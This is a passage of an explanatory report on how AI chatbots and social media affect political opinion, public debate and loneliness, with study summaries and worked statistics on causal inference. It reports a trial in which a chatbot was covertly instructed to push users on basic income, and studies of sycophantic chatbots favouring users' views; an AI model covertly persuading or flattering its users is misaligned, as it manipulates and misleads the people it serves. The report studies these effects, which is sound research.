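| Change in support for a $1,500 monthly payment (percentage points) | 1 | 21 |
| 95% confidence interval for that change | −1.6 to 3.7 | 16.9 to 24.9 |

The covert effect on the full set of questions was only just significant, and the 1-point change in support for the payment was not statistically significant.

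One reason is that the subject rarely came up. The chatbot mentioned basic income in only about 3.4% of conversations, and 40% of the people with the covert version never saw it mentioned. This was despite the researchers adding economic news and suggested topics after five weeks to create more openings.

Rarity can't be the whole explanation, though. Being assigned the covert version raised the share of people who received at least one persuasive message by 51 percentage points. If the messages affected only the people who received them, the effect on those people was roughly

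0.034 / 0.51 = 0.07 standard deviations

which is still only a fifth of the effect of the open conversation. People whose earlier chats suggested more openings received more than twice as many persuasive messages as those with few, but their opinions moved no further. A passing remark about basic income while somebody plans a household budget is probably just much less persuasive than a sustained argument.

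Timing somewhat exaggerates the contrast. The researchers measured the effect of the open conversation immediately, but many of the covert messages were days or weeks old by the final survey. Among people who had an opening for the topic in the last 24 hours, the covert effect was 0.10 standard deviations, although these people may have differed from the rest in other ways.

The results should reduce fears that a company could quietly change its users' minds by altering a chatbot's instructions. Weekly surveys showed no sign that the effect grew over time. Users also rated the covert version as slightly more biased and were slightly less willing to recommend it or keep using it. A company that pushed harder would presumably persuade more people but would also be easier to catch.

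But the study covered one issue over eight weeks, and the chatbot mentioned it at most once in a relevant conversation. Velez and colleagues changed only the chatbot's instructions, whereas a company could also train a model to be more persuasive. Even a 1-point change could matter in a close election if it all favoured one side.

The trial also provides little evidence about polarisation, because the chatbot argued against each person's view. Had it been more persuasive, it would have brought supporters and opponents of basic income closer together. A chatbot that agrees with its user a little every day for years is the kind of slow influence most likely to drive people apart. It would meet less resistance, since people seem to mistake agreement for fairness. But it would also have few opportunities to discuss politics. Velez and colleagues cite figures from Anthropic showing that about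 0.5% of American conversations with Claude in late September 2026, weeks before the midterms, concerned elections or voting.

### When people choose their own chatbot

In most trials, researchers decide which chatbot each person uses. Outside trials, people choose for themselves, which can reverse the result. Suppose political opinion runs from 0 (left) to 10 (right), and the left-wing party's supporters average 3 while the right-wing party's average 7. Suppose also that one chatbot argues for position 2 and another for position 8, and that each moves its users a quarter of the way towards the position it argues for.

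| Who uses which chatbot | Left-wing party | Right-wing party | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody uses either | 3 | 7 | 4 |
| Everyone uses the left-wing chatbot | 2.75 | 5.75 | 3 |
| Everyone uses the right-wing chatbot | 4.25 | 7.25 | 3 |
| Each side uses its own | 2.75 | 7.25 | 4.5 |

A trial that randomly assigned people to either chatbot would find that both narrow the gap by a quarter. If the same chatbots went on sale and each party's supporters chose their own, the gap would widen. The trial would correctly measure the effect of assigning chatbots at random, but not the effect of letting people choose them.

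Some people seem to choose chatbots that share their politics. *On the Effectiveness of Fact Checking Information* (He, Horne and Nevo, 2026) cites preliminary evidence that Republicans on X tend to choose Grok over Perplexity, a more neutral chatbot, when they want a post checked. Some chatbots are already openly partisan, including two of the seven tested for Brookings' *Is the politicization of generative AI inevitable*.

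People who choose a partisan chatbot can still get accurate information from it. He and colleagues ran two experiments in which 705 people checked news headlines with a left-leaning or right-leaning chatbot. Participants used both chatbots in one experiment and chose between them in the other. Fact-checks from either chatbot lowered trust in false headlines and raised trust in true ones, even when the chatbot leaned the opposite way from the user. But people also changed their minds when the chatbot was wrong. An accurate partisan chatbot could correct its own side's myths for people who might not listen to anyone else, while an inaccurate one could spread those myths.

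Whether self-selection polarises people also depends on which positions the chatbots argue for. If the two invented chatbots argued for 4 and 6 instead of 2 and 8, the gap would shrink from 4 to 3.5 even if each side used its own chatbot, because each chatbot would be more moderate than its typical user.

A simulation by the Financial Times journalist John Burn-Murdoch suggests that the leading chatbots moderate the opinions of people with extreme views. In *Social media is populist and polarising; AI may be the opposite*, Burn-Murdoch used survey data to create artificial users with realistic opinions. According to Hvylya's *Grok nudges right, GPT nudges left*, the simulation covered 61 topics and matched users to chatbots using data on which ones each party's supporters prefer. The chatbots leaned in different directions, but on average they drew hardliners on both sides away from extreme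 beliefs, even when given the user's politics.

Competition may not make chatbots much more flattering either. Conlon and Schwardmann sent the opening messages from their experiment to 102 other models from 17 companies. All of them favoured the user's leaning, but models have not become clearly more sycophantic since 2024. Participants in the experiment also found the more sycophantic version of the chatbot slightly less useful than the ordinary one. Rathje and colleagues found that people preferred agreeable chatbots, but the two findings are compatible because Rathje and colleagues compared agreeable chatbots with one that challenged people's beliefs. Users may like some agreement but find too much of it tiresome.

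That preference would still be enough to sort people by party. A conservative could choose a chatbot because it seems less irritating on immigration than its rivals, even if it doesn't praise their every opinion. The simulation can't show how often this would happen, because its artificial hardliners stay until the end of the conversation, while real ones can switch to another chatbot.

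## Does AI make public debate simpler or more uniform?

Chatbots tend to make the same few arguments when asked the same question, and people's texts are more alike when they write with AI help. It is much less clear that public debate itself has become more uniform. One of the main findings from Reddit has several possible explanations, and another has been withdrawn by its author. There is hardly any evidence on whether debate has become simpler.

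### Measuring a debate

Researchers count the distinct arguments in a debate and measure how varied its wording and sources are. They also measure civility, using human raters or software that imitates their ratings.

A fifth measure, integrative complexity, is scored from 1 to 7 and captures whether a writer acknowledges trade-offs. *The Language of Dialogue Is Complex* (2019) explains that it combines recognising more than one perspective with showing how the perspectives are connected.

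Here are two invented comments on a plan to charge people for driving into a city centre.

Comment A: "The charge is theft. The charge will kill the shops, and only idiots want the charge."

Comment B: "The charge would clean the air, but nurses on night shifts have no bus. The council's survey suggests exempting them would cost little, so I'd back it with that exemption."

| Feature | Comment A | Comment B |
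|---|---|---|
| Distinct arguments | 2 | 3 |
| Integrative complexity (1–7) | 1 | About 5 |
| Different words divided by total words | 11/16 = 0.69 | 27/30 = 0.90 |
| Sources mentioned | 0 | 1 |
| Civility | Insults opponents | No insults |

Comment B does better on every measure. But if a chatbot helped a thousand residents to post versions of it, the whole debate would contain only three arguments. *Human Thinking under Plural LLM Assistance* (2026) distinguishes the quality of one text from the variation across many people. Suppose twelve residents each make two arguments and cover ten different ones between them. With AI help, each makes the same four. The average comment now contains twice as many arguments, but the number of different arguments in the debate has fallen from ten to four.

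### Reddit before and after ChatGPT

Wang, Anbudurai and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Polarize Ideologically but Moderate Affectively in Online Political Discourse*, analysed 6.9 million posts and comments from r/politics, Reddit's largest political forum. They compared the three months before ChatGPT's release on 30 November 2022 with the three months after it. Political talk varies with the seasons, so they subtracted the change over the same months a year earlier:

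effect = (after − before, 2022–23) − (after − before, 2021–22)

They scored each comment from −1 (liberal) to +1 (conservative) by comparing its phrases with those each party used in Congress in 2021. For example, Democrats were more likely to use the phrase "gun violence", and Republicans "gas prices".

After ChatGPT's release, comments by liberal-leaning authors moved 0.003 to the left and comments by conservative-leaning authors moved 0.003 to the right. According to Wang and colleagues, this is enough to move a typical comment into the most extreme 30% on its side. Such a small shift can do that only because the comments are clustered tightly on the scale. The measure also relies on counting phrases, so it can't distinguish a change of position from a change of subject. For example, someone who starts complaining about gas prices will look more conservative, even if they blame the oil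 companies.

The software's ratings of hostility and toxicity both fell by about 1%. People became less hostile towards their own side as well as towards opponents. Hostility in conservatives' replies, for example, fell by 0.0058 when they answered other conservatives and by 0.0055 when they answered liberals. Wang and colleagues interpret the overall decline as a fall in affective polarisation, but it looks more like a slightly politer forum than warmer feelings towards opponents.

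The researchers couldn't see who had used ChatGPT, so they looked for signs of it: longer comments, more passive verbs, wording that an older language model could easily predict, and low human-likeness scores from a detector that OpenAI released in 2019. For some analyses, they labelled the 30% of comments with the lowest scores as AI-assisted, which they would have done even if nobody had used AI. The detector also gave the average comment only a 28.6% chance of being human, although three of the four three-month periods in the data came before ChatGPT existed. The label therefore shows little more than that a comment resembles AI writing.

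Replies with this label shifted more than others from their author's usual stance towards the stance of the message they answered. Liberals sounded more liberal when answering other liberals and more moderate when answering conservatives. The first effect was stronger overall, which Wang and colleagues attribute to sycophancy. If they are right, each thread could become more uniform while the forum as a whole becomes more divided.

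The best evidence that AI played a part is that the move to the extremes was about four times as large among less active authors, whose writing also became more AI-like. But in the same months, the United States held midterm elections (8 November), a congressional committee referred Donald Trump for prosecution (December), and the House of Representatives needed 15 ballots to elect a Speaker (January). Wang and colleagues repeated the analysis as if ChatGPT had come out three weeks, six months or a year earlier, and found no similar polarisation.

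Those checks were about political slant. The fall in hostility is harder to credit to ChatGPT, because people may become less hostile after an election, and even comments labelled as human-written became calmer. Wang and colleagues suggest that people adapted to the politer tone of AI-written comments, but the end of the campaign is a simpler explanation.

### A finding that disappeared

*Asymmetric Discourse Homogenization on Reddit Was a Text-Length Artifact* (Liu, 2026) withdrew a claim from three months earlier that conservatives on Reddit had begun to write more alike after ChatGPT's release, while progressives had not. The mistake matters because other researchers use similar measures.

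Software turns each comment into a long list of numbers, called an embedding, that is meant to represent its meaning. For two comments with lists a and b,

similarity = (a · b) / (|a| × |b|)

which equals 1 when the lists point in exactly the same direction. With the software Liu first used, longer comments seem more alike whatever they are about. Cutting the same 20,000 comments from 150 words to 10 lowered their average similarity from 0.968 to 0.904, eight times the effect that Liu had reported. Conservatives' comments had shrunk from about 109 words in 2019 to 61 in 2022, and then stopped shrinking. Their similarity score fell and levelled off in step, and the levelling off looked like an effect of ChatGPT.

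When Liu switched to better software and compared comments of similar length, the jump in similarity among conservatives shrank from 0.96 standard deviations to 0.13, too small to distinguish from zero. If the data start in 2021 instead of 2019, similarity does rise in the conservative forum, but it rises more among the forum's left-leaning users. In the two forums Liu studied, left and right came to write more like each other between 2019 and 2022, before ChatGPT was released.

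Liu and Shu (2026), in *Embedding Cosine Measures Text Length Before It Measures Homogenization*, found the same problem on Stack Exchange, a group of question-and-answer sites. Answers on two technical sites seemed to become much more alike after ChatGPT's release. The jump remained when Liu and Shu replaced every answer with a random one of about the same length, because it came from answers becoming longer. They also reviewed 31 studies of uniformity, 12 of which compared different periods, and could not confirm that any of the 12 had adjusted its similarity scores for length. Claims that online writing has become more uniform since 2022 therefore need to be checked for the effect of length.

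### Writing with AI help

Experiments avoid many of these problems because people write at the same time on the same subject. *How Did Writing Change At CHI?* (2026) summarises two of the best known. Padmakumar and He found that argumentative essays varied less between authors when people wrote them with a chatbot. Doshi and Hauser found that AI ideas improved individual short stories but made the stories more alike. Liu and Shu rechecked the second result with three kinds of software and found that it still held.

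A larger study by Kim, Chang and colleagues, *Argument Collapse* (2026), compared essays that five AI models wrote by themselves with 1,039 essays that people wrote for *New York Times* debates and 448 from the magazine *Boston Review*. The researchers counted an argument as unique if no other essay in the same group made substantially the same one.

| Share of arguments that were unique | People | AI models |
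|---|---|---|
| Main arguments, *New York Times* | 65.3% | 3.4% |
| Main arguments, *Boston Review* | 78.6% | 18.4% |
| Supporting points in *New York Times* essays with the same main argument | 41.0% | 9.1% |

In a debate about whether Americans are too obsessed with cleanliness, all five models recommended keeping basic hygiene but giving up on total sterility. Only two of the nine human writers argued this. Others wrote about religious purification or how ideas of hygiene differ between cultures.

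The gap probably overstates the difference between chatbots and ordinary people, since editors tend to invite contributors who will disagree. The models also had only the question, whereas someone using a chatbot can supply their own view. When Kim, Chang and colleagues gave each model a human writer's main argument, background and tone, the models' supporting points varied more from one writer to the next, but only 18.4% were unique.

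In *How AI writing assistance distorts perceptions of AI users and their opinions*, Röttger, Hackenburg and colleagues (2026) tested what happens when people control the final text. They asked 1,501 British adults to write paragraphs on political issues. A chatbot then wrote its own version from each person's rating of the issue, their bullet points or their full paragraph, and the person could edit it. Participants edited the AI version only 23% of the time and preferred it to their own in 63% of cases.

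Other people then rated both versions without knowing that AI was involved. On 100-point scales, writers seemed 7.8 points more confident, 4.5 points more extreme and 3.7 points less angry with AI help. They also came across as more like one another on 22 of 29 measures, partly because AI changed the weakest writing most. It made people who had seemed unsure look 18.3 points more confident, but added only 2.6 points for those who already seemed confident. Some of this uniformity may be welcome, since a hesitant writer with a good point might get a fairer hearing.

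Making writers seem more extreme is harder to defend, and most of them disliked the idea. In a follow-up experiment, Röttger and colleagues had the chatbot produce several drafts and used software to choose the one predicted to best preserve the writer's stance. This cut the exaggeration by about half, but people then preferred the AI version in only 48.8% of cases, down from 58.9%. Developers who want satisfied users therefore have little reason to fix the problem.

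Abdulhai, White and colleagues seem to have found the opposite in *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language* (2026). In their study, 100 people wrote about whether money leads to happiness, and heavy chatbot use was associated with nearly 70% more essays that took neither side. The researchers randomly assigned access to the chatbot, but people chose how much to use it, so those without firm views may have relied on it most. The two results may also differ because Röttger and colleagues' chatbot always had the writer's position to work from. A chatbot may overstate an opinion it is given but avoid taking sides when it has to supply one, and either tendency could make a debate more uniform.

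### Is debate becoming simpler?

None of these studies scored integrative complexity, so the evidence on simplification is indirect, and it is mixed. *How Did Writing Change At CHI?* cites an analysis of 880,000 texts in which AI made the writing less complex but left the core content the same. Simpler language doesn't necessarily mean simpler arguments, because a plainly written argument can still deal with a difficult trade-off.

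The AI essays in *Argument Collapse* also reached recommendations sooner. In the *New York Times* debates, a supporting paragraph was followed directly by a proposal 29.4% of the time in the models' essays and 12.3% of the time in people's essays. People more often went on to develop their case. Yet the models hedged more and tried to balance different interests. Their shared answer about cleanliness acknowledges a trade-off, so it might score higher for complexity than a bold essay about religious purification. AI could therefore make the typical contribution to a debate more complex while reducing the number of different ideas readers see.

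### Do summaries and single answers drop minority arguments?

Suppose a council receives 1,000 responses to a plan for a new square, and 15 of them point out that blind people won't be able to find the edge of the road. An AI summary of the five most common concerns would leave this one out, even though it may be the most important.

Researchers have started to test whether AI summaries leave out some people's views. *Can AI Truly Represent Your Voice in Deliberations?* (2025) asked people whether their opinion differed from that of most Americans, and measured how well AI summaries of 1,000 opinions represented those who said yes, compared with everyone else. *Fair Representation in Parliamentary Summaries* (2025) identifies what a summary attributes to each speaker, which can reveal missing speakers and misattributed words. But the first test covered only two questions and the second concerns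 only parliamentary summaries, so it is unknown how often AI summaries in general omit minority views.

The evidence about chatbots' own answers is better. When Kim, Chang and colleagues told five models to make their essays as different as possible, a typical model still produced only about half of the arguments that people had made. Together, the models produced 98.1% of the arguments that several people had made, but only 67.8% of those that only one person had made. Someone who asks one chatbot for one answer will see far fewer of these arguments.

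Training may make models' arguments even more uniform. Two models trained on human preferences, of the kind developers use to tune chatbots, favoured essays with common arguments over essays with unique ones in about 66% to 75% of debates. Training can turn a mild preference for flattery into a habit, and could do the same with a mild preference for familiar arguments. However, *What and Whose Knowledge?* (2025) found that the variety of factual claims in models' answers has generally increased over time, so newer models won't necessarily be narrower.

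### How AI can widen a debate

A chatbot can also raise arguments that a group has missed. Vuk, Sarasua and Gilardi (2025) tested this in *LLM-Based Bot Broadens the Range of Arguments in Online Discussions*, with two trials of 1,786 and 2,611 people. Groups of four or five spent ten minutes discussing whether hospitals and doctors should use AI. In some groups, a bot compared the conversation with a list of arguments from 66 experts. After two, five and eight minutes, it asked whether the group had considered an argument from the list that had not come up.

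In the first trial, groups with the bot raised an average of 16.2 distinct arguments, compared with 14.7 in groups without it. In the second, the increase ranged from about 5% to 13%, depending on how the researchers introduced the bot. Labelling it as AI made no significant difference. The researchers counted arguments using the bot's own list, which may have favoured it. In the second trial, people in most of the groups with the bot felt that the discussion represented their views and other people's less well. Perhaps they resented the interruptions, or realised how much they had overlooked.

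Results from more open discussions are mixed. *AI-human hybrid conversations* (2026) reports a four-day experiment with 221 students in nine discussion threads. The average similarity between the students' own contributions was 0.40 without AI participants and 0.30–0.31 with them, which suggests a wider range of ideas with AI. However, nine threads is a small sample, and differences in length can distort similarity scores. In another experiment, reported in *The Impact of Generative AI on Social Media* (2025), AI tools broadened participation and led people to write more, but risked making the conversation worse.

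AI can also help people who disagree to find common ground. Tessler, Evans and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?*, describe a Google DeepMind system called the Habermas Machine, which works in five steps:

1. Each member of a small group writes down an opinion.
2. One model drafts a set of possible group statements, for example 32.
3. A second model predicts how each person would rank them.
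4. The system combines the rankings as in a ranked-choice election, and the group sees the winner or a few leading candidates.
5. People criticise the statement they prefer, and the system repeats the process to revise it.

*The Almost Intelligent Revolution* (2026) reports that the study involved 5,734 people in the UK. According to *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026), more than 56% of participants preferred the system's statements to those of human mediators, and groups were less divided afterwards. The first statements weighted minority views in proportion to the number of people who held them, and the revised statements gave those views more than proportional weight. So a summary doesn't have to drop minority arguments if the people who made them can object.

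Reaching agreement is still different from having a varied debate. *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* cites Volpe, a scholar who argues that building a system to maximise consensus may conflict with the purpose of deliberation. A council deciding on a traffic charge may find an agreed statement very useful, but it should also publish the objections.

AI can improve a discussion without pushing people towards agreement. *Leveraging AI for democratic discourse* (Argyle, Bail and colleagues, 2023) reports a trial in which some participants in divisive political conversations received AI suggestions for rewording their messages, which they could accept, change or ignore. Their partners rated the conversations more highly, and both people became more willing to let opponents express their views, but their policy positions did not change.

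A chatbot that speaks for absent people is riskier. *The Empty Chair* (2025), which describes a tool for raising missing perspectives in policy discussions, warns that models portray minority groups less accurately than others and often caricature them. A planning committee that asked a chatbot what wheelchair users think of a new square might get a plausible stereotype and feel less need to invite wheelchair users themselves.

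## Why is it hard to prove that an AI system caused a social effect?

Researchers can't observe how someone who used a chatbot or a feed would have fared without it, so they have to estimate its effect by comparing that person with other people. This comparison can mislead them because users often differ from non-users to begin with. Random assignment removes that problem, but most trials last only weeks, are poor at detecting small effects, and change one person's feed while everyone else's stays the same.

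### What a causal effect is

Suppose Maria talks to an AI companion for a year and then scores 7 on the loneliness scale that runs from 3 to 9. If she would have scored 6 without the companion, its effect on her was

Y(with) − Y(without) = 7 − 6 = 1

where Y stands for the outcome. A survey can reveal the 7, but no survey can reveal the 6. Statisticians call this the fundamental problem of causal inference. Bak-Coleman, Lewandowsky and colleagues (2025), in *Moving towards informative and actionable social media research*, point out that it applies to societies as well as individuals. There is no second United States that never had Facebook.

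Researchers can still estimate an average effect by comparing groups. When people decide for themselves whether to use a system, the comparison mixes two things:

users' average − non-users' average = average effect on users + gap that would have existed anyway

The last term is selection bias. Random assignment makes it zero on average.

A study also has to define what "without the system" means. Maria might have spent those evenings with friends, watching television or lying awake. The companion could have the real effect of leaving her lonelier than an evening with friends would, and the equally real effect of leaving her less lonely than lying awake would.

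### People choose what they use

In a hypothetical group of 1,000 people, 200 are lonely. Half of the lonely people and a tenth of the others start using an AI companion heavily, and it has no effect on anyone.

| | Heavy users | Everyone else |
|---|---|---|
| Lonely | 100 | 100 |
| Not lonely | 80 | 720 |
| Total | 180 | 820 |
| Share who are lonely | 56% | 12% |

Suppose lonely people are more likely to use an AI companion app heavily, but the app has no effect on loneliness. A survey could still find that heavy users were more than four times as likely to be lonely as other people. If the researchers had measured loneliness before anyone downloaded the app, they could have compared heavy users with other people who were equally lonely at the start, and they would have found no difference.

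Surveying the same people twice, as Zhang and colleagues did with Character.AI users, helps researchers judge whether an AI system caused an effect, but they can adjust only for what they measured. If a man's marriage ended the week after the first survey, the break-up could explain both why he downloaded the app and why he was lonelier a year later.

Social media research has the same problem. Adolescents with a mental health condition spend an average of 50 minutes more a day on social media than those without one, according to the University of Cambridge's *Thousands of UK schoolchildren to take part in major study*. The apps may have contributed to their illness, or unwell teenagers may spend more time at home with a phone. Differences in who chooses to use a product can also hide harm. If outgoing people are the first to try a new chatbot, its users may look happier than average even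 if it is making them less happy.

### Small effects need large trials

A common formula gives the number of people that a simple trial needs in each of its two groups:

people per group = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² / d² ≈ 15.7 / d²

Here d is the effect size in standard deviations. The 1.96 corresponds to a 5% significance level, and the 0.84 to 80% power, meaning an 80% chance of detecting the effect if it exists.

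| Effect (standard deviations) | People needed per group |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 63 |
| 0.125 | About 1,000 |
| 0.05 | About 6,300 |
| 0.025 | About 25,000 |

Detecting an effect half as large takes four times as many people. Coast FM's *Hundreds of teenagers to be banned from using social media* describes a British government pilot that planned to divide 300 teenagers among four sets of rules for six weeks. With 75 teenagers in each group, a comparison of any two groups could reliably detect only effects of about 0.46 standard deviations or larger. A pilot that size can show whether parents manage to enforce a curfew, but it would probably miss a realistic effect on sleep or schoolwork.

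Measuring each person several times makes an estimate more precise. Zhao and colleagues recruited enough people to detect an effect of 0.3 standard deviations, but they surveyed each person once before the break from AI and four times during it. They estimated that the longer break reduced loneliness by 0.10. The 95% confidence interval, calculated from the published p-value, is roughly 0.01 to 0.19, so the true effect could be almost nothing or nearly twice the estimate.

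Large trials of social media have found effects smaller than that. In *The Effect of Deactivating Facebook and Instagram on Users’ Emotional State*, Allcott, Gentzkow and colleagues (2025) had people leave one of the two platforms for the six weeks before the 2020 US election. An index of happiness, depression and anxiety improved by 0.060 standard deviations for those who left Facebook and 0.041 for those who left Instagram.

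The Instagram result was no longer statistically significant after the researchers adjusted for the number of tests they had run, as the magazine Reason (2025) pointed out. The adjustment matters because a study that tests 20 unrelated outcomes at the 5% level has a 64% chance of at least one false positive (1 − 0.95²⁰) when the system has no effect.

A trial can fail to detect a real effect. Suppose a trial with 1,000 people per group finds that a chatbot raised loneliness by 0.02 standard deviations, with a confidence interval from −0.07 to 0.11. An increase of 0.05 is also consistent with these data, so the trial doesn't show that the chatbot has no effect on loneliness. If 5% of people were severely lonely before and scores follow a bell curve, an increase of 0.05 would make more than 5,000 additional people severely lonely for every million users.

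A company that wants to show its product is safe should state in advance the smallest effect that would matter, then run a trial large enough for the confidence interval to exclude it.

### Averages can hide the people who are harmed

If a chatbot made only one user in 50 lonelier by one standard deviation, average loneliness would rise by 0.02 standard deviations, and a trial would need about 39,000 people per group to detect the change. If researchers knew in advance which users were vulnerable and recruited only them, they would need fewer than 20 per group.

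Researchers usually don't know in advance which groups are vulnerable, so they look for them after the trial. Business Today's *Switch off, feel better* (2026) reports that women aged 18 to 24 who left Instagram improved by 0.111 standard deviations, almost three times the average for Instagram. Young women may really be more affected, but anyone who divides a sample by age, sex and platform will find some group that stands out by chance. Allcott, Gentzkow and colleagues describe this part of their analysis as exploratory. A new trial that recruited only young women could confirm the result.

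### One person's feed and everyone else's

The usual analysis of a trial assumes that one participant's outcome doesn't depend on what happens to the others. Researchers call such dependence spillover, and social media produces it by design. Bak-Coleman and colleagues cite an experiment in which some American Facebook users could announce that they had voted and see how many others had done so. The feature directly produced 60,000 extra votes, and another 280,000 came through users' friends. A trial that counted only the direct effect would have missed more than four-fifths of the total.

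Spillover can also hide an effect by reaching the comparison group. Suppose ranked feeds make people 2 points colder towards the other party through the posts they read, and another 3 points colder because politicians and journalists everywhere have learned to write angrier material. People whom researchers move to a chronological feed would still be exposed to that angrier material. The trial would therefore measure an effect of 2 points, even though people would be 5 points warmer in a world without ranked feeds.

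There is some evidence for this second route. Bak-Coleman and colleagues describe a study by Frimer and colleagues that found a 23% rise in incivility among American politicians, which Frimer's team attributed partly to the approval that uncivil tweets had received. If that is right, the effect reaches people who have never used the app.

An AI system can also affect people who don't use it, through their friends. A person with a chronological feed still sees whatever their friends found in ranked feeds and passed on. If half the students in a hall of residence start confiding in a chatbot, the other half might have fewer people to talk to. Both halves could become lonelier by the same amount, and a trial comparing them would show no difference.

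Bak-Coleman and colleagues conclude that trials on individuals will generally underestimate the effects of social media on society. That is plausible, but trials can also overestimate effects, as in the paper's example of notes that correct misleading posts. These notes work well in experiments but often appear on the platform after a post has already spread. The possibility of spillover also does not make a null result evidence of harm. A claim that ranked feeds have polarised a country through its politicians still requires evidence that the feeds changed what politicians wrote.

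### Weeks of data about years of use

Taking a platform away may not undo its effects, just as someone who had studied French on an app for five years would still speak French after a week without it. Bak-Coleman and colleagues use a similar example to make this point. The X trial by Gauthier and colleagues fits this explanation, since turning the algorithm on changed opinions and turning it off did not.

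Short breaks can lead researchers to the wrong conclusion. A smoker who quits for two weeks becomes irritable and may gain weight, so a two-week trial might suggest that smoking keeps people calm and prevents weight gain. Someone who gives up an AI companion may likewise feel worse for two weeks but better after six months.

In an article carried by Nordot, Matthew Gentzkow said of the 2020 trials that six weeks away from a platform cannot show how the world would have looked if the platform had never existed. The trials also did not rule out that the platform contributed to polarisation over a longer period.

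Longer trials have their own difficulty, because companies change their products. A year-long study of a commercial chatbot might begin with one model and end with another that flatters users less. Researchers can avoid this by running their own copy of a model, but by the time they publish, few people may still be using anything like it.

### People drop out, misremember and guess

Random assignment makes groups comparable at the start of a trial, but they may not stay comparable if more people drop out of one group than another. In the trial by Zhao and colleagues, 86% of those assigned to two weeks without AI completed the final survey, compared with 74% of those assigned to one day. Money may explain part of the gap, since participants earned a bonus of $80 for sticking to the longer break and $5.71 for sticking to the shorter one.

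Uneven dropout can make a break appear to reduce loneliness when it doesn't. Suppose 30% of each group are lonely and the break has no effect. In each group, 14 people in every hundred drop out at random. In the comparison group, another 12 of the original hundred drop out, all of them people who aren't lonely. Among those left, 35% of the comparison group are lonely, compared with 30% of the group that took the break. This example is close to the worst case. Zhao and colleagues got similar estimates when they gave extra weight to people who resembled the dropouts, although weighting can only correct for characteristics that the researchers recorded. The trials of leaving Facebook and Instagram also had uneven dropout, according to Northeastern University.

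Most outcomes in this field are self-reported. Two weeks after the break ended, those who had gone without AI for longer reported spending 0.43 standard deviations less time on it than the comparison group. But among the 326 people who shared their ChatGPT records, there was no significant difference in time spent or messages sent. The smaller sample may have missed a real difference, or people may have reported the habits they hoped they had. Researchers can check reported screen time against usage records, but they have no similar records for checking reported loneliness.

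Participants may also guess what a study is about and answer accordingly. People who have given up Facebook know that they have, and many will have read that Facebook is bad for them. Allcott, Gentzkow and colleagues asked their comparison group to leave too, but only for the first week. This makes the groups' experiences more alike, but it means the study compares six weeks away with one week, which could show a smaller effect than comparing six weeks with none.

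A poor comparison can make a result almost impossible to interpret. Fang and colleagues had no group without a chatbot, and they acknowledged that holidays or the season could explain changes that occurred across all their groups. Guingrich and Graziano had their comparison group play word games, which rules out the season as an explanation, but the games may have had effects of their own. In the Facebook and Instagram trials, people spent much of the time they saved on other apps, so the trials measured the effect of replacing one app with others more than the effect of putting the phone away.

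### Taking access away

Despite these problems, asking existing users to stop is often the most practical design. Zhao and colleagues point out that trials which introduce people to AI can only study new users, and that people who have never used it are becoming harder to find. They also found that the break reduced loneliness more among people who had had their ChatGPT accounts longer, but that the effect didn't depend on how many minutes a day people used it. This may be because AI changes people's social habits over years, but early adopters may also differ from others in many ways.

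*The Welfare Effects of Social Media* (Allcott, Braghieri and colleagues, 2019) reports the best-known trial of this kind. People who left Facebook for the four weeks before the 2018 US midterm elections spent more time with family and friends, and more time watching television alone. They knew less about the news, were less politically polarised and reported higher well-being. They also used Facebook much less after the trial. In 2020, by contrast, leaving Facebook or Instagram had little or no effect on people's political views or their opinion of opposing parties. Two elections are too few to show whether the platform, the voters or the details of the trials caused the different results.

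Studies that ask people to stop using AI assume that stopping reverses the effects of starting. They can also include only people who agree to stop. Zhao and colleagues accepted only people who were willing to give up AI for $40 a week, which excluded anyone who would refuse that offer, including someone in love with a chatbot. Such studies will therefore tend to miss the most dependent users.

### Encouraging people instead of assigning them

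Researchers can randomly offer some people an incentive to use a system more, or less, and leave the decision to them. Suppose a free subscription raises the share of people who use an AI companion by 20 percentage points and raises average loneliness by 1 point on a 100-point scale. If the offer affected only the people it persuaded, then

effect on those persuaded = change in outcome / change in use = 1 / 0.20 = 5 points

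The calculation assumes that the offer affects people's loneliness only by changing their use of the companion, and that it discourages no one from using it. The result applies only to people who use the companion because of the offer. Those who would have used it anyway might react very differently.

The method needs about 25 times as many participants to detect an effect as a trial in which everybody complied, because the offer changes the behaviour of only one person in five. The difference between the groups is therefore only a fifth of the effect on those persuaded.

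*Testing the causal impact of social media usage around the globe* (Rathje, Ašimović and colleagues, 2025) sets out a plan for a large experiment of this sort, following pilots with 894 people in three countries. Participants will receive financial incentives to cut their time on social media. The AXA Research Fund says the project covers more than 8,000 people in 23 countries. The range of countries is valuable because most earlier trials took place in the United States and Western Europe. The money itself could cheer people up and distort the results, particularly in countries where it buys more. Paying the comparison group the same amount for another task would help.

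### Launches and outages

Sometimes a company creates something like an experiment by accident. If a service opens in some places before others, researchers can compare how the two sets of places change. Suppose the share of students with symptoms of depression rises from 20% to 25% at colleges that get a new social network this year, and from 20% to 22% at colleges that have to wait. Then

effect = (25 − 20) − (22 − 20) = 3 percentage points

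Comparing the two sets of colleges assumes that both would have changed by the same amount without the network. That assumption would be wrong if the company launched first at colleges where stress was already rising.

Facebook opened to American colleges one after another in its early years. Braghieri, Levy and Makarin used this staggered rollout in a study that Bak-Coleman and colleagues discuss, and found that Facebook's arrival worsened students' mental health. Whole campuses joined at about the same time, so the estimate includes some of the effects that students had on one another, which is a great advantage of such studies. However, Facebook in the mid-2000s was very different from a modern feed, and no one can repeat the experiment.

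Outages remove a service from everyone at once, including people who would never volunteer to stop using it. The AI Security Institute looked for signs of withdrawal in a Reddit forum during Character.AI's outages. A stronger study would survey a random sample of users at regular intervals, so that some surveys happened to fall during an outage, and compare those answers with answers from ordinary days.

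To use an outage to measure how a chatbot affects people's mood, researchers would have to assume that nothing else affecting mood happened at the same time. That assumption would be false if the server failed because millions of people were discussing a terrorist attack. Most outages also last only hours, so they can show how people react to losing a chatbot but not how years of using it have affected them.

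### Assigning whole communities

The most direct way to deal with spillover is to randomise groups of people who know each other. A 13-year-old who is the only one in her class with a limit on social media may feel left out, but if her whole year group had the limit, they might all go to the park instead.

A trial in the English city of Bradford is testing whether limiting social media use affects teenagers' anxiety. Researchers will randomly assign 30 to 36 school year groups, with pupils aged 12 to 15, according to the ISRCTN trial registry's *The IRL Trial* (2026). For six weeks, an app will limit half of the year groups to an hour of social media a day, with none between 9pm and 7am. The other pupils will install the same app without the limits. The main outcome is self-reported anxiety. The researchers hope to finish the analysis by mid-summer 2027, according to the University of Cambridge.

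Randomising groups reduces precision, because classmates resemble one another. The standard correction divides the number of participants by

1 + (m − 1) × ρ

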